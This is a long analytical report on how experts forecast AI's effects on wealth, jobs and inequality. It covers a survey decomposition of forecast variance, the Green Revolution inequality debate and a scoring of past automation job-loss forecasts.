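To find out how much of the spread came from disagreement about AI, the researchers needed to know how sure respondents were. For some outcomes, including the wealth share, respondents had given a low, a middle and a high figure, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each respondent's figures and pooled the curves. They had no low or high figures for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged those two into one.

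They measured the spread of the pooled forecasts by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, splits it into four parts:

V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

Y is the outcome, R is the scenario that occurs, I is the forecaster, E is an average and V is a variance. The first term measures how unsure each forecaster is about the outcome within a scenario, and the second measures how much forecasters disagree about it. The third measures how unsure each forecaster is about which scenario will occur, and the fourth measures how much forecasters disagree about that.

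For an example with invented numbers, suppose Anna and Ben forecast the top-10% wealth share in 2050.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Wealth share if rapid | Wealth share otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 80% | 78% |
| Ben | 20% | 76% | 72% |

Both attach a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to every forecast. Their own uncertainty within scenarios therefore contributes 5², or 25.

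The next step is to pool their forecasts for each scenario, weighting each forecast by the probability its forecaster gives that scenario. Anna gives rapid progress a 60% chance and Ben gives it 20%, so her forecast gets three-quarters of the weight and the pooled forecast is 79%. Without rapid progress, Ben's forecast gets two-thirds of the weight and the pooled forecast is 74%. The weighted variance of the two forecasts around these figures is 3 with rapid progress and 8 without it. Rapid progress has an average probability of 40%, so disagreement within scenarios contributes 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8, or 6.

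The pooled forecasts for the two scenarios are only 5 points apart, which limits the effect of whichever one occurs. With these forecasts, Anna's 60% implies a wealth share of 77% and Ben's 20% implies 75%. Each is one point from the average, so their disagreement about AI contributes 1 to the variance. Their own uncertainty about which scenario will occur contributes 5, which is the squared gap of 25 times 0.2, the average of 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.8.

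| Source of variance | Anna and Ben | As a share | Economists' real forecasts, wealth share in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 25 | 67.6% | 79.0% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 6 | 16.2% | 19.0% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario | 5 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Disagreement about which scenario | 1 | 2.7% | 0.1% |

Anna thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Ben does, but this difference accounts for only 1 of the 37 points of variance. Among the real economists, such disagreement accounts for almost none of the variance. They disagree far more about what happens within a scenario, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points of wealth share, and their own uncertainty within scenarios is larger still, at about 5.7 points. An economist who forecasts 73% and another who forecasts 77% therefore hardly contradict each other, since each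 would consider the other's number quite likely.

A quarter of the economists gave rapid AI progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But their median forecast of the wealth share is only 5 points higher with rapid progress than overall, so raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% changes the expected wealth share by less than one point. The same difference in probability would matter a great deal to someone who believes that full automation would cut wages by 85%, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

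### How well does the finding hold up?

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios could have biased the result. Economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario was, with the middle half of them giving it probabilities from 17% to 60%. After the merger, the researchers counted any effect of that disagreement as disagreement about economics. For wealth, the effect must be small. The economists' median forecasts for 2050 are 73.1% with slow progress and 75% with moderate progress, so moving 43 points of probability from one scenario to the other changes the forecast by only about 0.8 points.

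The vagueness of the scenarios is a more serious problem. Two economists may both imagine rapid progress, one with excellent robots and one without, and the formula would count the resulting gap between their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it covers both AI that only just surpasses people at most tasks and AI that can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse only in the second case.

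Anchoring may have biased the finding in the same direction. The survey website prominently displayed past data, and the wealth share has stayed between 62.7% and 73.2% since the mid-1980s. If this drew forecasts towards past values, the scenarios would look more alike than people believed, and disagreement about AI would seem less important. The researchers also capped the pooled forecasts of economic growth at 10% a year, though some AI experts had predicted much faster growth.

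The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147, about 3%, finished the survey. They kept the 121 who met their criteria. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of especially well-known economists. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but weighting cannot correct for opinions that made people more or less willing to take an eight-hour survey about AI.

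AI may already be passing some of the thresholds for 2030. The slow scenario requires AI to succeed on only half of one-day software jobs by then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, and has found that this length is growing fast. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an OpenAI test of professional tasks that take people seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a person's 83% of the time.

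The moderate scenario requires success on almost all five-day jobs, and longer freelance projects are often messier than test questions. Tawil also cites a test of freelance projects that take people several days, of which the best system in March 2026 completed about 4% to a professional standard. Models have improved a lot since then, and the 39% chance that economists gave to slow progress now looks too high, at least for work at a computer.

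Some economists may have reached the same view. In February 2026, economists in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate and repeated survey, gave the rapid-progress scenario a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the main study. In July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. But the panel's forecasts of economic outcomes hardly differed from those in the main study, as one would expect if Karger's team is right.

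The survey is therefore good evidence that mainstream economists differ more about the economy than about AI, but much weaker evidence about their disagreement with people who expect machines to do everything. Cunningham may well be right about that disagreement, and his list of published forecasts includes more of it.

### How fast will AI spread?

Experts who assume the same AI can still disagree about how it will affect jobs and how soon. Tawil sorts participants in the jobs debate into three camps. The "alarmed", who include Korinek and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades. The "excited", such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work than it removes.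 A person's camp doesn't always indicate what they think about inequality. Tawil puts Acemoglu among the patient, for example, but Acemoglu expects AI to widen the gap between capital and labour income.

In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Anton Shenk traces the range of growth forecasts to assumptions about whether AI will master hard tasks, whether institutions will slow its adoption, and whether AI can automate research. He writes about how much the economy will grow, not who will get the proceeds, but all three assumptions also affect who gains.

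Shenk reports that Acemoglu and Korinek disagree about how well AI will handle hard tasks. Acemoglu thinks AI easily learns tasks whose results anyone can check, such as preparing a tax return, but will struggle to diagnose a cough or teach teenagers, where success depends on context and may not be obvious for some time. Korinek thinks tasks lie on a continuous scale of difficulty and that AI will keep mastering harder ones. Their forecasts differ by more than the 25-fold gap Shenk describes, because Acemoglu's 0.71% is a productivity gain over ten years and Korinek's 18% is growth in a single year.

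If Acemoglu is right, copywriters' pay should fall while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep theirs. If Korinek is right, AI will reach those occupations too, and Shenk expects pay gaps between occupations to shrink. But the gaps could shrink simply because AI pushes down wages in one occupation after another, which few people would count as a gain for the lower paid.

Even very capable AI may spread slowly. Economists in the Karger survey gave this reason most often for expecting modest growth. People who expect slow adoption point out that factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. They also argue that unreliable AI saves less labour than it seems to, because somebody may still have to check all the work of a model that is right 99% of the time. Licensing and liability rules also add delays, especially in health care.

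The alarmed reply that the savings are too large for firms to ignore, since top American lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour. Adoption also doesn't have to wait for old firms to reorganise if new ones can take their customers. Tawil cites an experiment in which researchers trained randomly chosen start-ups in ways to use AI, and those start-ups then earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. This is decent evidence that small, new companies can adopt AI quickly, but it is weak evidence about hospitals, where a new competitor needs the same licences as an old one.

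The pace of change affects who loses as well as how much the economy grows. If an occupation shrinks over thirty years, many of its workers can retire, and the loss falls mostly on young people who would have entered it. If it shrinks over three years, experienced workers lose their jobs mid-career and compete with each other for whatever work is left.

### Will enough new work appear?

The excited camp expects AI to create new work in three ways. Workers can do more of the valuable tasks when AI does the routine ones, people who save money on cheaper services will spend it on something else, and AI will make new kinds of business possible. About 60% of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, which gives this view some support. Tawil also cites a study of Finnish manufacturers, in which firms that adopted new automation technologies between 1994 and 2018 increased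 employment by 23%, largely because they used the machines to make new products. Competitors may have lost jobs as these firms grew, so the study doesn't show that total employment rose.

The alarmed camp points to cases like a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one supervisor. Productivity rises and three jobs disappear, because customers don't buy more groceries when the checkout is automatic. Much of the dispute is about how much more people will buy when a service becomes cheaper. They may buy so much more that employment grows, as the excited camp expects for health care, education and software. Or they may buy only a little more, as happened with food when farming became more productive. Tawil doubts that companies would bring twice as many lawsuits if lawyers charged half as much.

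Even if demand grows, AI may do the additional work, so the outcome still depends on AI's capabilities. Therapy, construction and hospitality can absorb displaced office workers only as long as people do those jobs better or more cheaply than machines, or customers prefer a person.

The survey suggests that experts disagree more deeply about work than about wealth. Disagreement within scenarios makes up 40% of the variance in economists' 2050 forecasts of the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), about twice its share for wealth. Among AI experts it makes up 62%. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects participation to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The same economists expect unemployment of only 6%. They seem to think that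 many people who lose work will stop looking for it, in which case the unemployment rate would leave out most of the losses.

### Who will own the capital, and what will governments do?

Shenk's assumption about research raises the question of who owns the computers. The number of human researchers has always limited the supply of new ideas. If AI can do research, that supply will depend on computing power instead, and growth could become extremely fast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect such scientific breakthroughs. If AI does the research, the computers' owners could collect income that would otherwise go to scientists and engineers, unless competition forced them to pass the savings on to customers.

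The camps also disagree about how the income will be used. The alarmed expect AI companies and their customers to reinvest it in data centres and further automation, which replaces more workers. The excited expect people to spend it on things they want other people to provide, such as care, teaching and crafts, which returns part of it to workers as wages.

Economists' forecasts of the labour share are closer to the alarmed view. Overall, they expect it to fall by 5.5 percentage points by 2050, the same as the shift towards capital that Rockall and colleagues assumed in their British model. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect a drop of 10.5 points, close to the 10.2 that the model produced when firms chose how much AI to adopt. The match is only weak confirmation, because economists who publish on AI have probably read much of the same research.

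Forecasts of wealth also depend on guesses about politics. Economists often mentioned taxes and redistribution when they explained their forecasts, and some respondents thought that rapid progress would make a universal basic income inevitable. Two people can agree about AI, jobs and profits and still give different figures for the wealth share because only one expects a new tax. In the survey, this counts as disagreement within a scenario, so some of the 19% may reflect different expectations about future governments rather than about how the economy works.

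People who agree on a forecast can still disagree on policy. Economists and the public gave the same median forecasts for the wealth share in 2050, 75% overall and 80% with rapid progress. But 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Most economists preferred retraining. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares public figures' arguments about AI, describes a similar split between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. It finds that both men expect AI to eliminate jobs. Half of their underlying disagreements are about whether the gains will spread and whether the job losses will correct themselves, and the other half are about what is owed to people harmed by a change that benefits people on average.

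## Did the Green Revolution favour rich farmers, and why did the argument last so long?

Forecasts of who will gain from AI are hard to judge partly because most of the outcomes lie in the future. Economists have fifty years of evidence on a similar dispute about farming. In the mid-1960s, plant breeders released varieties of wheat and rice that greatly increased harvests in Asia and Latin America, a change that became known as the Green Revolution. Supporters expected the rural poor to eat better and earn more, while critics expected rich farmers to take the gains and buy out their neighbours. Researchers have since settled parts of the dispute, but they still disagree about whether the new crops made rural societies more unequal.

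### The seeds and the two predictions

The new varieties were short plants that put more of their growth into grain and less into straw than older varieties. Kerr and Kolavalli (1999), in *Impact of Agricultural Research on Poverty Alleviation*, a review for the network of research centres that bred many of these crops, explain that the plants turned fertilizer into grain far more efficiently than traditional varieties. They also responded well to irrigation, and the first rice varieties needed pesticides. Without these inputs, the early varieties yielded less than the ones they replaced. But the seeds were cheap, and farmers could replant part of each harvest without losing yield. A farmer with one hectare could therefore use them as easily as a farmer with fifty, if he could pay for the fertilizer and water.

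Kerr and Kolavalli set out the opposing predictions as two chains of cause and effect. In the optimistic chain, higher yields raise farmers' incomes, bigger harvests require more workers, food gets cheaper, and growth in farming creates jobs elsewhere. In the pessimistic chain, wealthy farmers adopt the new seeds because they already have land, credit and influence. Farmers who don't adopt them earn less and may lose their land. Many labourers lose their jobs, pesticides poison some of those who remain, and middlemen keep the gains from lower farm prices. Some critics expected this to end in civil war.

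Ruttan (2002), in *Controversy About Agricultural Technology*, traces the pessimistic prediction partly to Marx and Lenin, who thought that modern technology and capitalism would divide peasants into commercial farmers and landless labourers. He argues that their mistake was to think mainly of machines. Tractors favour large farms because an owner can supervise one driver more easily than many teams of bullocks. Seeds and fertilizer can be used in any quantity and produce more when each field gets close attention, which a family can give more cheaply than hired workers under an overseer. This is a good reason to doubt that the seeds had to favour large farms, but it doesn't show that small farmers could get water for their fields or loans for fertilizer.

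### Who gains when food gets cheaper?

New seeds can hurt farmers who never plant them by lowering the price of wheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two farmers each grow 2 tonnes of wheat at a cost of $80 a tonne and sell it for $100 a tonne, so each makes $40. One adopts the new seeds and harvests 3 tonnes at a cost of $65 a tonne. So many other farmers do the same that the price falls to $85. The adopter now makes $60, while the other farmer, whose harvest and costs haven't changed, makes $10.

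If the country could export any amount of wheat at $100 a tonne, the price wouldn't fall. The adopter would make $105 and the other farmer would still make $40. The gap between them would widen from $50 to $65, but neither would have lost anything. People who buy wheat wouldn't get lower prices.

Many poor rural households buy and sell food, work for neighbours, and hire neighbours at harvest time. A table in Kerr and Kolavalli, based on comments by the economist Alain de Janvry, shows how the optimistic scenario would affect different kinds of household. Changes that help a household are marked with a plus sign, and changes that hurt it with a minus sign.

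| Household, on balance | Bigger, cheaper harvest | More demand for labour | Higher wages | Cheaper food | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells food, sells labour | + | + | + | − | Unclear |
| Buys food, sells labour | + | + | + | + | Gain |
| Sells food, hires labour | + | − | − | − | Unclear |
| Buys food, hires labour | + | − | − | + | Unclear |
| Landless: buys food, sells labour | none | + | + | + | Gain |

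The only certain winners are households that buy food and sell labour, which are mostly poor. A big commercial farmer, who sells food and hires workers, gets a larger harvest but also takes three losses. This result is nearly the reverse of what the critics predicted, but it follows from the optimistic assumptions. Kerr and Kolavalli point out that landless workers could lose if wages rose but days of work fell. Where many people are unemployed, extra demand for labour may create jobs without raising wages. A farmer who can't adopt the seeds doesn't get the gain in the first column.

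The table also helps explain why the studies disagreed. Researchers who measured only farm profits, only wages or only food prices could all be right about their own column but wrong about whether a household gained or lost overall. The economist Peter Hazell (2008), in *An Assessment of the Impact of Agricultural Research in South Asia*, attributes much of the controversy to such partial studies.

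Even a complete account of a household can miss losses to some of its members. In the part of the Gambia that Joachim von Braun and Patrick Webb studied, women traditionally grew rice on their own plots. When more productive methods arrived, rice became a crop for the whole extended household, under the control of its male head. The women switched to groundnuts and cotton, with less access to fertilizer and other supplies than the men.

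### What Freebairn counted

By the 1990s the literature was so large and divided that Donald Freebairn's *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?* (1995) treated the studies themselves as data. Freebairn wanted to know which general conclusions the research could support and, as he put it in a working paper, what caused "the different interpretations".

His best-known result is that about 80% of studies found that inequality had worsened. Kerr and Kolavalli report this figure and give the total as 324 papers. Hazell reports that of 307 studies, 40% found that income became more concentrated, 12% found that its distribution stayed the same or improved, and 48% reached no conclusion. The two accounts roughly agree if the 80% refers only to studies that reached a conclusion, since 40 out of 52 is 77%. In that case, the usual summary is misleading, because only 40% of all the studies found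 that inequality had worsened.

Studies of Asia also reached more favourable conclusions than studies of other regions, and among the studies of Asia, those by Asian authors were more favourable than those by authors from elsewhere. Kerr and Kolavalli associate favourable findings with quantitative analysis and unfavourable ones with case studies by Western authors, but according to Hazell, local case studies gave the most favourable results and broad essays the least. Because these accounts conflict, the link between method and conclusion is too uncertain to rely on.

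Kerr and Kolavalli suspect that researchers on all sides emphasised whatever they felt most strongly about. The pattern fits that suspicion, but unbiased researchers could have produced it too. Suppose the new seeds widened income gaps in 30% of districts where land was fairly evenly divided and in 80% of districts where landlords dominated. If local researchers did four-fifths of their studies in the first kind of district and the rest in the second, they would report wider gaps in 40% of their studies. If foreign researchers did the reverse, they would report wider gaps in 70%. The two groups would seem biased even though every study was correct. To separate bias from real differences between places, researchers from both groups would have to study the same villages with the same methods.

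Bias could also come from sources other than nationality. Much of the favourable evidence comes from people with ties to the institutions that bred or promoted the seeds. Hazell, like Kerr and Kolavalli, published a review with or for those institutions' research network, and Ruttan wrote partly to defend genetically modified crops against similar criticism.

Freebairn also didn't grade the studies by quality, so an essay with little data could count as much as a careful survey. Nearly all the studies measured inequality rather than poverty, so a study of a village where the poor earned more than before would still count towards the 80% if the rich gained proportionally more. His count is good evidence that many researchers believed inequality had risen, but weak evidence about how much it rose and hardly any evidence about whether the poor were worse off.

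### Did small farmers catch up?

Kerr and Kolavalli report that early studies overwhelmingly found that wealthy farmers adopted the new crops first, while later studies found that the gap had narrowed. Wealthy farmers heard about the seeds sooner, could afford a failed harvest, and could pay for fertilizer months before they sold any grain. Banks lent to them more readily, and where irrigation depended on private wells, wealthy farmers could afford to drill them.

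Ruttan thinks even the early gap was often small. In three districts of Pakistan in 1969–70, farms of less than 12.5 acres grew the new varieties on 73% of their wheat land, compared with 79% on farms of more than 50 acres. In a study of 36 Asian villages coordinated by the International Rice Research Institute, only one village, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, had a significant gap in adoption between large and small farms, and its landholdings were extremely unequal. These figures count strongly against the claim that large farmers monopolised the seeds. But Ruttan takes the Pakistani figures as typical of areas where the new varieties grew well, so we can infer little from them about farmers on dry land.

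In *The Green Revolution reconsidered*, Hazell and Ramasamy (1991) followed the spread of the new rice in southern India. Small farmers were slow to adopt it, but nearly all farmers eventually did. The incomes of small farmers and landless labourers rose by about the same percentage as those of large farmers, so the absolute gaps widened. Kerr and Kolavalli add that the same researchers found wider income gaps between irrigated and unirrigated villages. Poor people in an unirrigated village could therefore keep up with their neighbours while the whole village fell behind irrigated ones.

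The effect on labourers also looked different over time. In Laguna, a province of the Philippines, the share of rice farms with tractors rose from 26% in 1966 to 90% in 1975, while the share growing the new varieties rose from zero to 94%. Tractors halved the work of preparing the land, but farmers spent more than twice as many days weeding, and total labour rose from 88 to 106 days per hectare. In northern India, one economist found no significant effect on the demand for rural labour in the first years. Another, studying a later period, found that real wages had risen in Punjab and other parts of the north but had stagnated or fallen in parts of India where few farmers grew the new crops.

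Labour's share of farm income nevertheless fell in some areas. Critics blamed the seeds, but Ruttan replied that the rural population was growing quickly at the same time, and that more people looking for work would have pushed wages down and rents up even without new technology. He may well be right, though his argument depends on what would have happened without the new seeds, which nobody could observe.

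There is also evidence that small farmers did not simply catch up. Freebairn found that later studies were no more favourable than earlier ones. Hazell objects that Freebairn left out studies that returned to the same place years later, which tended to find better long-term results. The objection is reasonable, but Hazell co-wrote one of his two examples, and the other appeared in 2007, twelve years after Freebairn's review. Small farmers who adopted the seeds later could also still fall behind, because the first adopters sold bigger harvests before prices fell and could spend the profits on land.

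Tarique Niazi reaches a much darker conclusion about Pakistan than Ruttan's figures suggest. Using four decades of data, he finds that income and assets became more unequally distributed, and that secure tenancies and rural employment declined. This doesn't directly contradict Ruttan's figures, which measure who planted the seeds rather than who ended up with land and income. But Niazi's before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effects of the seeds from those of other changes over the same period.

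### Better comparisons

In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) measured the effect of the seeds on whole economies by using the fact that breeders released new varieties of different crops at different times. First, in 90 developing countries, they compared the yields of crops that had new varieties with the yields of crops that didn't have them yet. Then they combined these estimates with the mix of crops each country grew before the Green Revolution. A country that grew mostly wheat or rice benefited early and a lot, while one that grew mostly cassava benefited late and less. They could then test whether the countries with the luckier mix grew richer.

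Gollin and colleagues found that the new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44% between 1965 and 2010. They estimate that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, average income per person in developing countries would have been 17%, or $1,273, lower in 2010. These estimates assume that countries growing wheat and rice wouldn't have done better than others for other reasons. In support, they show that yields weren't already diverging before the new varieties arrived. They also argue that breeders targeted crops and problems that mattered in many countries, rather than countries with good prospects.

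This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of India before and after 1965, and it makes it hard to argue that the Green Revolution left developing countries poorer on average. It doesn't show who within each country received the extra income. The gains do seem to have differed between countries, because a ten-year delay would have meant a loss of only $392 per person in today's least developed countries.

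Evidence on poverty is more direct but less carefully controlled. According to Hazell (2003), between 50% and 65% of rural Indians were poor before the mid-1960s, and about a third were poor by 1993. He attributes much of the decline to cheaper food and growth in farming. In South Asia as a whole, however, the number of people living on less than a dollar a day was about the same in the 2000s as in 1975, roughly 450 million, because the population had grown.

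Newer work gives the critics some support. Leah Bevis (2024), in *The Green Revolution and Rural Inequality*, reports early evidence that the new crops increased inequality in land, rural income and women's education in India. She says the work is unfinished and should not yet be cited, so it deserves much less weight than a completed study. If her results hold up, they would fit with the findings of Gollin and colleagues, since average income and inequality can rise together, but less well with the hope that the early gaps would close once everybody had the seeds.

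### Land, credit and water

Researchers settled the question of who would adopt the seeds mainly by waiting, because surveys from the late 1960s could record who planted them first but not whether everyone else would follow. Better comparisons then settled most of the argument about average incomes. Neither waiting nor better comparisons could produce a single answer about who gained most, because the same seeds had different effects in different places.

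Small farms usually get more grain from each hectare than large ones, because family members work cheaply and need no supervision. In much of India this advantage shrank or disappeared as farmers began to rely on purchased inputs such as fertilizer. But the economist K. Subbarao found that small farms kept their advantage in Punjab and Haryana, where they could get credit, fertilizer and water. Farmers there had also come to depend on purchased inputs, so this dependence alone can't explain why the advantage shrank elsewhere.

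These conditions could change quickly. When the anthropologist Murray Leaf studied a village in Punjab in 1965, it had virtually no bank or cooperative credit. By 1978, new cooperatives were lending to large and small farmers alike, and small farmers had no trouble adopting new methods.

Land tenure, the rules about who owns land and how others may farm it, also mattered. *Technological Change, Inequality, and Social Unrest* (2025) combines estimates of how widely each Indian district adopted the new crops with digitised crime records. It finds that the new crops contributed to a wave of banditry, a crime associated with class conflict in farming societies. The effect was concentrated in districts where British colonial rulers had given landlords control of the land. A plausible explanation is that less of the gain from better harvests reached labourers in those districts as wages. If bandits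 had just followed the bigger harvests, banditry should have risen in the other districts too. The finding is good evidence that land tenure mattered, but not proof, because landlord districts may also have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their police.

Ruttan concludes that the new crops reinforced the existing distribution of land and income, helping to preserve equality where it was already fairly high and worsening inequality where it was not. Kerr and Kolavalli also conclude that social and economic conditions usually mattered more than the seeds. This is probably the most important point on which the two sides came to agree, and it means that both original predictions were too general. Someone who predicted in 1966 that the seeds would help or hurt the poor needed to specify the system of land ownership and the poor's access to credit and water.

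These conditions changed, partly because of the critics. Kerr and Kolavalli write that early findings about unequal adoption led to better markets for credit and fertilizer, and encouraged breeders to develop hardier plants. In the 1980s, new varieties spread to another 20 million hectares in India, three-quarters of it without irrigation. The pessimists were therefore partly wrong because people acted on their warnings. Ruttan, however, thinks the controversy confused people about the benefits and delayed them for farmers and consumers in poor countries. Both effects are possible, and nobody has measured which was larger.

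The argument also lasted because early impressions persisted after better data became available. Ruttan says that better studies had largely resolved the initial concerns among specialists by the mid-1970s, but that public opinion never changed to match. The *East and South Asia and the Pacific (ESAP) Report*, part of an international assessment of agriculture published in 2009, still cited works from the 1970s for the claim that India's big farmers captured the early benefits. The claim may well be true of those early years. But Ruttan exaggerates how much the specialists had resolved, since Freebairn found them still divided twenty years later. Kerr and Kolavalli explain the division more simply, saying that few researchers controlled for other causes of poverty and that those who tried used methods too different to compare.

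Researchers still haven't settled how the new crops affected inequality across whole countries, or how much land changed hands because of them. They agree more about regions. Income gaps between Indian regions widened, even though seasonal jobs in Punjab and Haryana spread some of the gains to the more than a million workers who travelled there each year from eastern India. Hazell concludes that agricultural research did more to reduce poverty in South Asia than to reduce inequality between households or regions.

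Even people who accept that institutions decided who gained can disagree about whether to blame the seeds. Kerr and Kolavalli say that continued poverty is not the fault of the technology. The economist Michael Lipton found that most small farmers eventually benefited, but that in some cases early adopters took all the gains and others ended up worse off. He usually blamed policies on land and supplies that favoured large farmers. He thought governments should assess new varieties against the local land tenure system before introducing them, because the seeds would harm poor people where policy disadvantaged them. A defender of the seeds compares what happened with a world that had less food, while a critic may compare it with one in which land reform came first.

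## How accurate were earlier forecasts of who would lose work to machines?

Forecasts about jobs are easier to check than the effects of the Green Revolution, which economists had to piece together from scattered surveys. The United States has counted workers by occupation for decades, and those counts show that forecasters have usually overestimated how many jobs machines would eliminate and how soon. Recent forecasts of AI's capabilities, by contrast, have been too low.

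A forecast of job losses can go wrong in three ways. Lee (2026), in *Position*, treats what AI can do, how firms use it and how the labour market responds as separate things to predict, and the same division fits older forecasts:

- **Capability:** the forecaster is wrong about what machines will be able to do.
- **Timing:** machines can eventually do the work, but they become good, cheap and common earlier or later than the forecaster expected.
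- **Employment response:** machines do the work on schedule, but the number of jobs doesn't change as expected, perhaps because customers buy more or employers give workers other tasks.

### Five forecasts and what happened

In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), the economists Leontief and Duchin projected American employment by occupation to the year 2000. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, published a report on factories, *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, in 1984. That year, J. David Roessner completed a study of office workers for the US Department of Labor. The table gives scores for these three forecasts, for Frey and Osborne's estimate, first released in 2013, and for one that the White House published in December 2016.

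| Forecast | Who would lose work | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief and Duchin | Clerical workers, whose share of jobs would fall from 17.8% to 11.4% with rapid automation | 2000 | The share fell to about 14% | Right direction, too fast |
| OTA | Less skilled factory workers, but without significant national unemployment | About 1990 | Unemployment fell, and the steepest factory losses came after 2000 | Right, but vague |
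| Roessner | Bank clerks, whose numbers would fall by a quarter | 2000 | The number of bank tellers rose slightly | Wrong about employment |
| Frey and Osborne | The 47% of workers in "high risk" occupations | Perhaps a decade or two | No general fall in employment by 2023 | Hard to score |
| White House | 2.2 to 3.1 million drivers | None | Driverless taxis operate in several cities, but most driving jobs remain | Impossible to score so far |

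Leontief and Duchin's forecast was more accurate than its 1986 date suggests. They did not expect dramatic unemployment as long as the economy managed the transition, and none occurred. The figure of 14% makes their forecast look slightly better than it was, because statisticians had since moved cashiers out of the clerical category, and there were more clerical workers in 2000 than in the early 1980s. But the jobs that people in the 1980s expected computers to eliminate did shrink later. *Growth Trends for Selected Occupations Considered at Risk from Automation* (2022), Michael Handel's study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, shows that between 1999 and 2018 the number of typists and word processors fell by 80%, switchboard operators by 71% and file clerks by 59%. A typist who was 50 in 1986 could have ignored the warning and retired before these losses, but one who was 25 would still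 have been of working age when they came.

Roessner's forecast shows how much predicted job losses depend on growth in demand. He estimated that new technology would cut the clerical time needed for a given amount of banking by 59% between 1980 and 2000. He extended past trends to predict that the amount of banking would grow by 82%, which would require 2 million clerks working at the 1980 pace. With the time savings, banks would need 824,000 clerks, compared with 1.1 million in 1980. If the amount of banking had grown by 143% instead, banks would have needed as many clerks as in 1980.

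Roessner's calculation assumed that cheaper banking wouldn't lead people to use banks more. It implied that the number of tellers would fall from about 411,000 to 290,000. Instead, the number rose modestly between 1980 and 2010, even though banks installed cash machines. This was partly because branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Besides underestimating demand, Roessner may have overestimated how much time office technology would save.

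The White House counted the jobs of heavy truck, delivery, bus and taxi drivers that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter, but it gave no deadline. Anyone who expected most of those drivers to be out of work by the early 2020s was wrong about the timing. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, so the claim that automated vehicles could do this work looks much stronger than it did a few years ago, at least on city streets.

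Estimates like this one also depend on how broadly the forecaster defines the group. Handel notes that some writers counted three million truck drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, although only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks. Some of those drove cement mixers, which are less suited to automation than trucks on long motorway routes.

### Why "susceptible to automation" is hard to score

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations with at least a 70% probability of becoming automatable over "some unspecified number of years". Researchers can't check these probabilities because the forecast has no date and there is no record of when machines became able to do each job. If companies still employ telemarketers in 2033, a defender of the forecast can say that machines will be able to do the job by 2040.

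A fall in employment wouldn't prove a forecast right either. Telemarketing employment fell by 51% between 2008 and 2018, but BLS researchers attribute most of that fall to caller ID and do-not-call registries. The occupation had already shrunk by 37% between 1999 and 2009.

Critics have sometimes replaced Frey and Osborne's estimate with a different claim that is easier to refute. Handel, for example, compares it with a 47% fall in the total number of jobs over 20 years, which Frey and Osborne did not predict. The comparison does show how unusual such a fall would be, since occupations that lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018 had employed only about 6% of workers in 1999.

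The think tank ITIF, which has long argued against fears of mass job loss, published a rival estimate in *Unfortunately Technology Will Not Eliminate Many Jobs* (2017). Its analysts went through the occupations by hand and judged that at most 8% of jobs were at high risk. That is much closer to the historical 6%, but like Frey and Osborne's higher figure, it is an estimate of risk rather than a forecast of how many jobs will disappear, so the same objection applies.

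### Did the scores at least rank occupations correctly?

Even without a date, the scores could be useful as a ranking, in which case occupations with high scores should have done worse than those with low scores. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, compared Frey and Osborne's scores with changes in employment between 2019 and 2024 for 70 occupations.

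| Frey and Osborne's score | Occupations | Number that shrank | Average change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | 21 | −3% |
| Moderate (30% to 69.9%) | 18 | 11 | −6% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | 8 | +8% |

The averages weight every occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it. Fashion models scored 98%, but their number grew by 131%. Without them, the high-scoring occupations shrank by about 6% on average, the same as the moderate ones. The scores therefore separated the safest occupations from the rest, but they were little help in predicting what would happen to any particular one, since half of the low-scoring occupations shrank too. The period also includes the pandemic, which affected some occupations far more than others.

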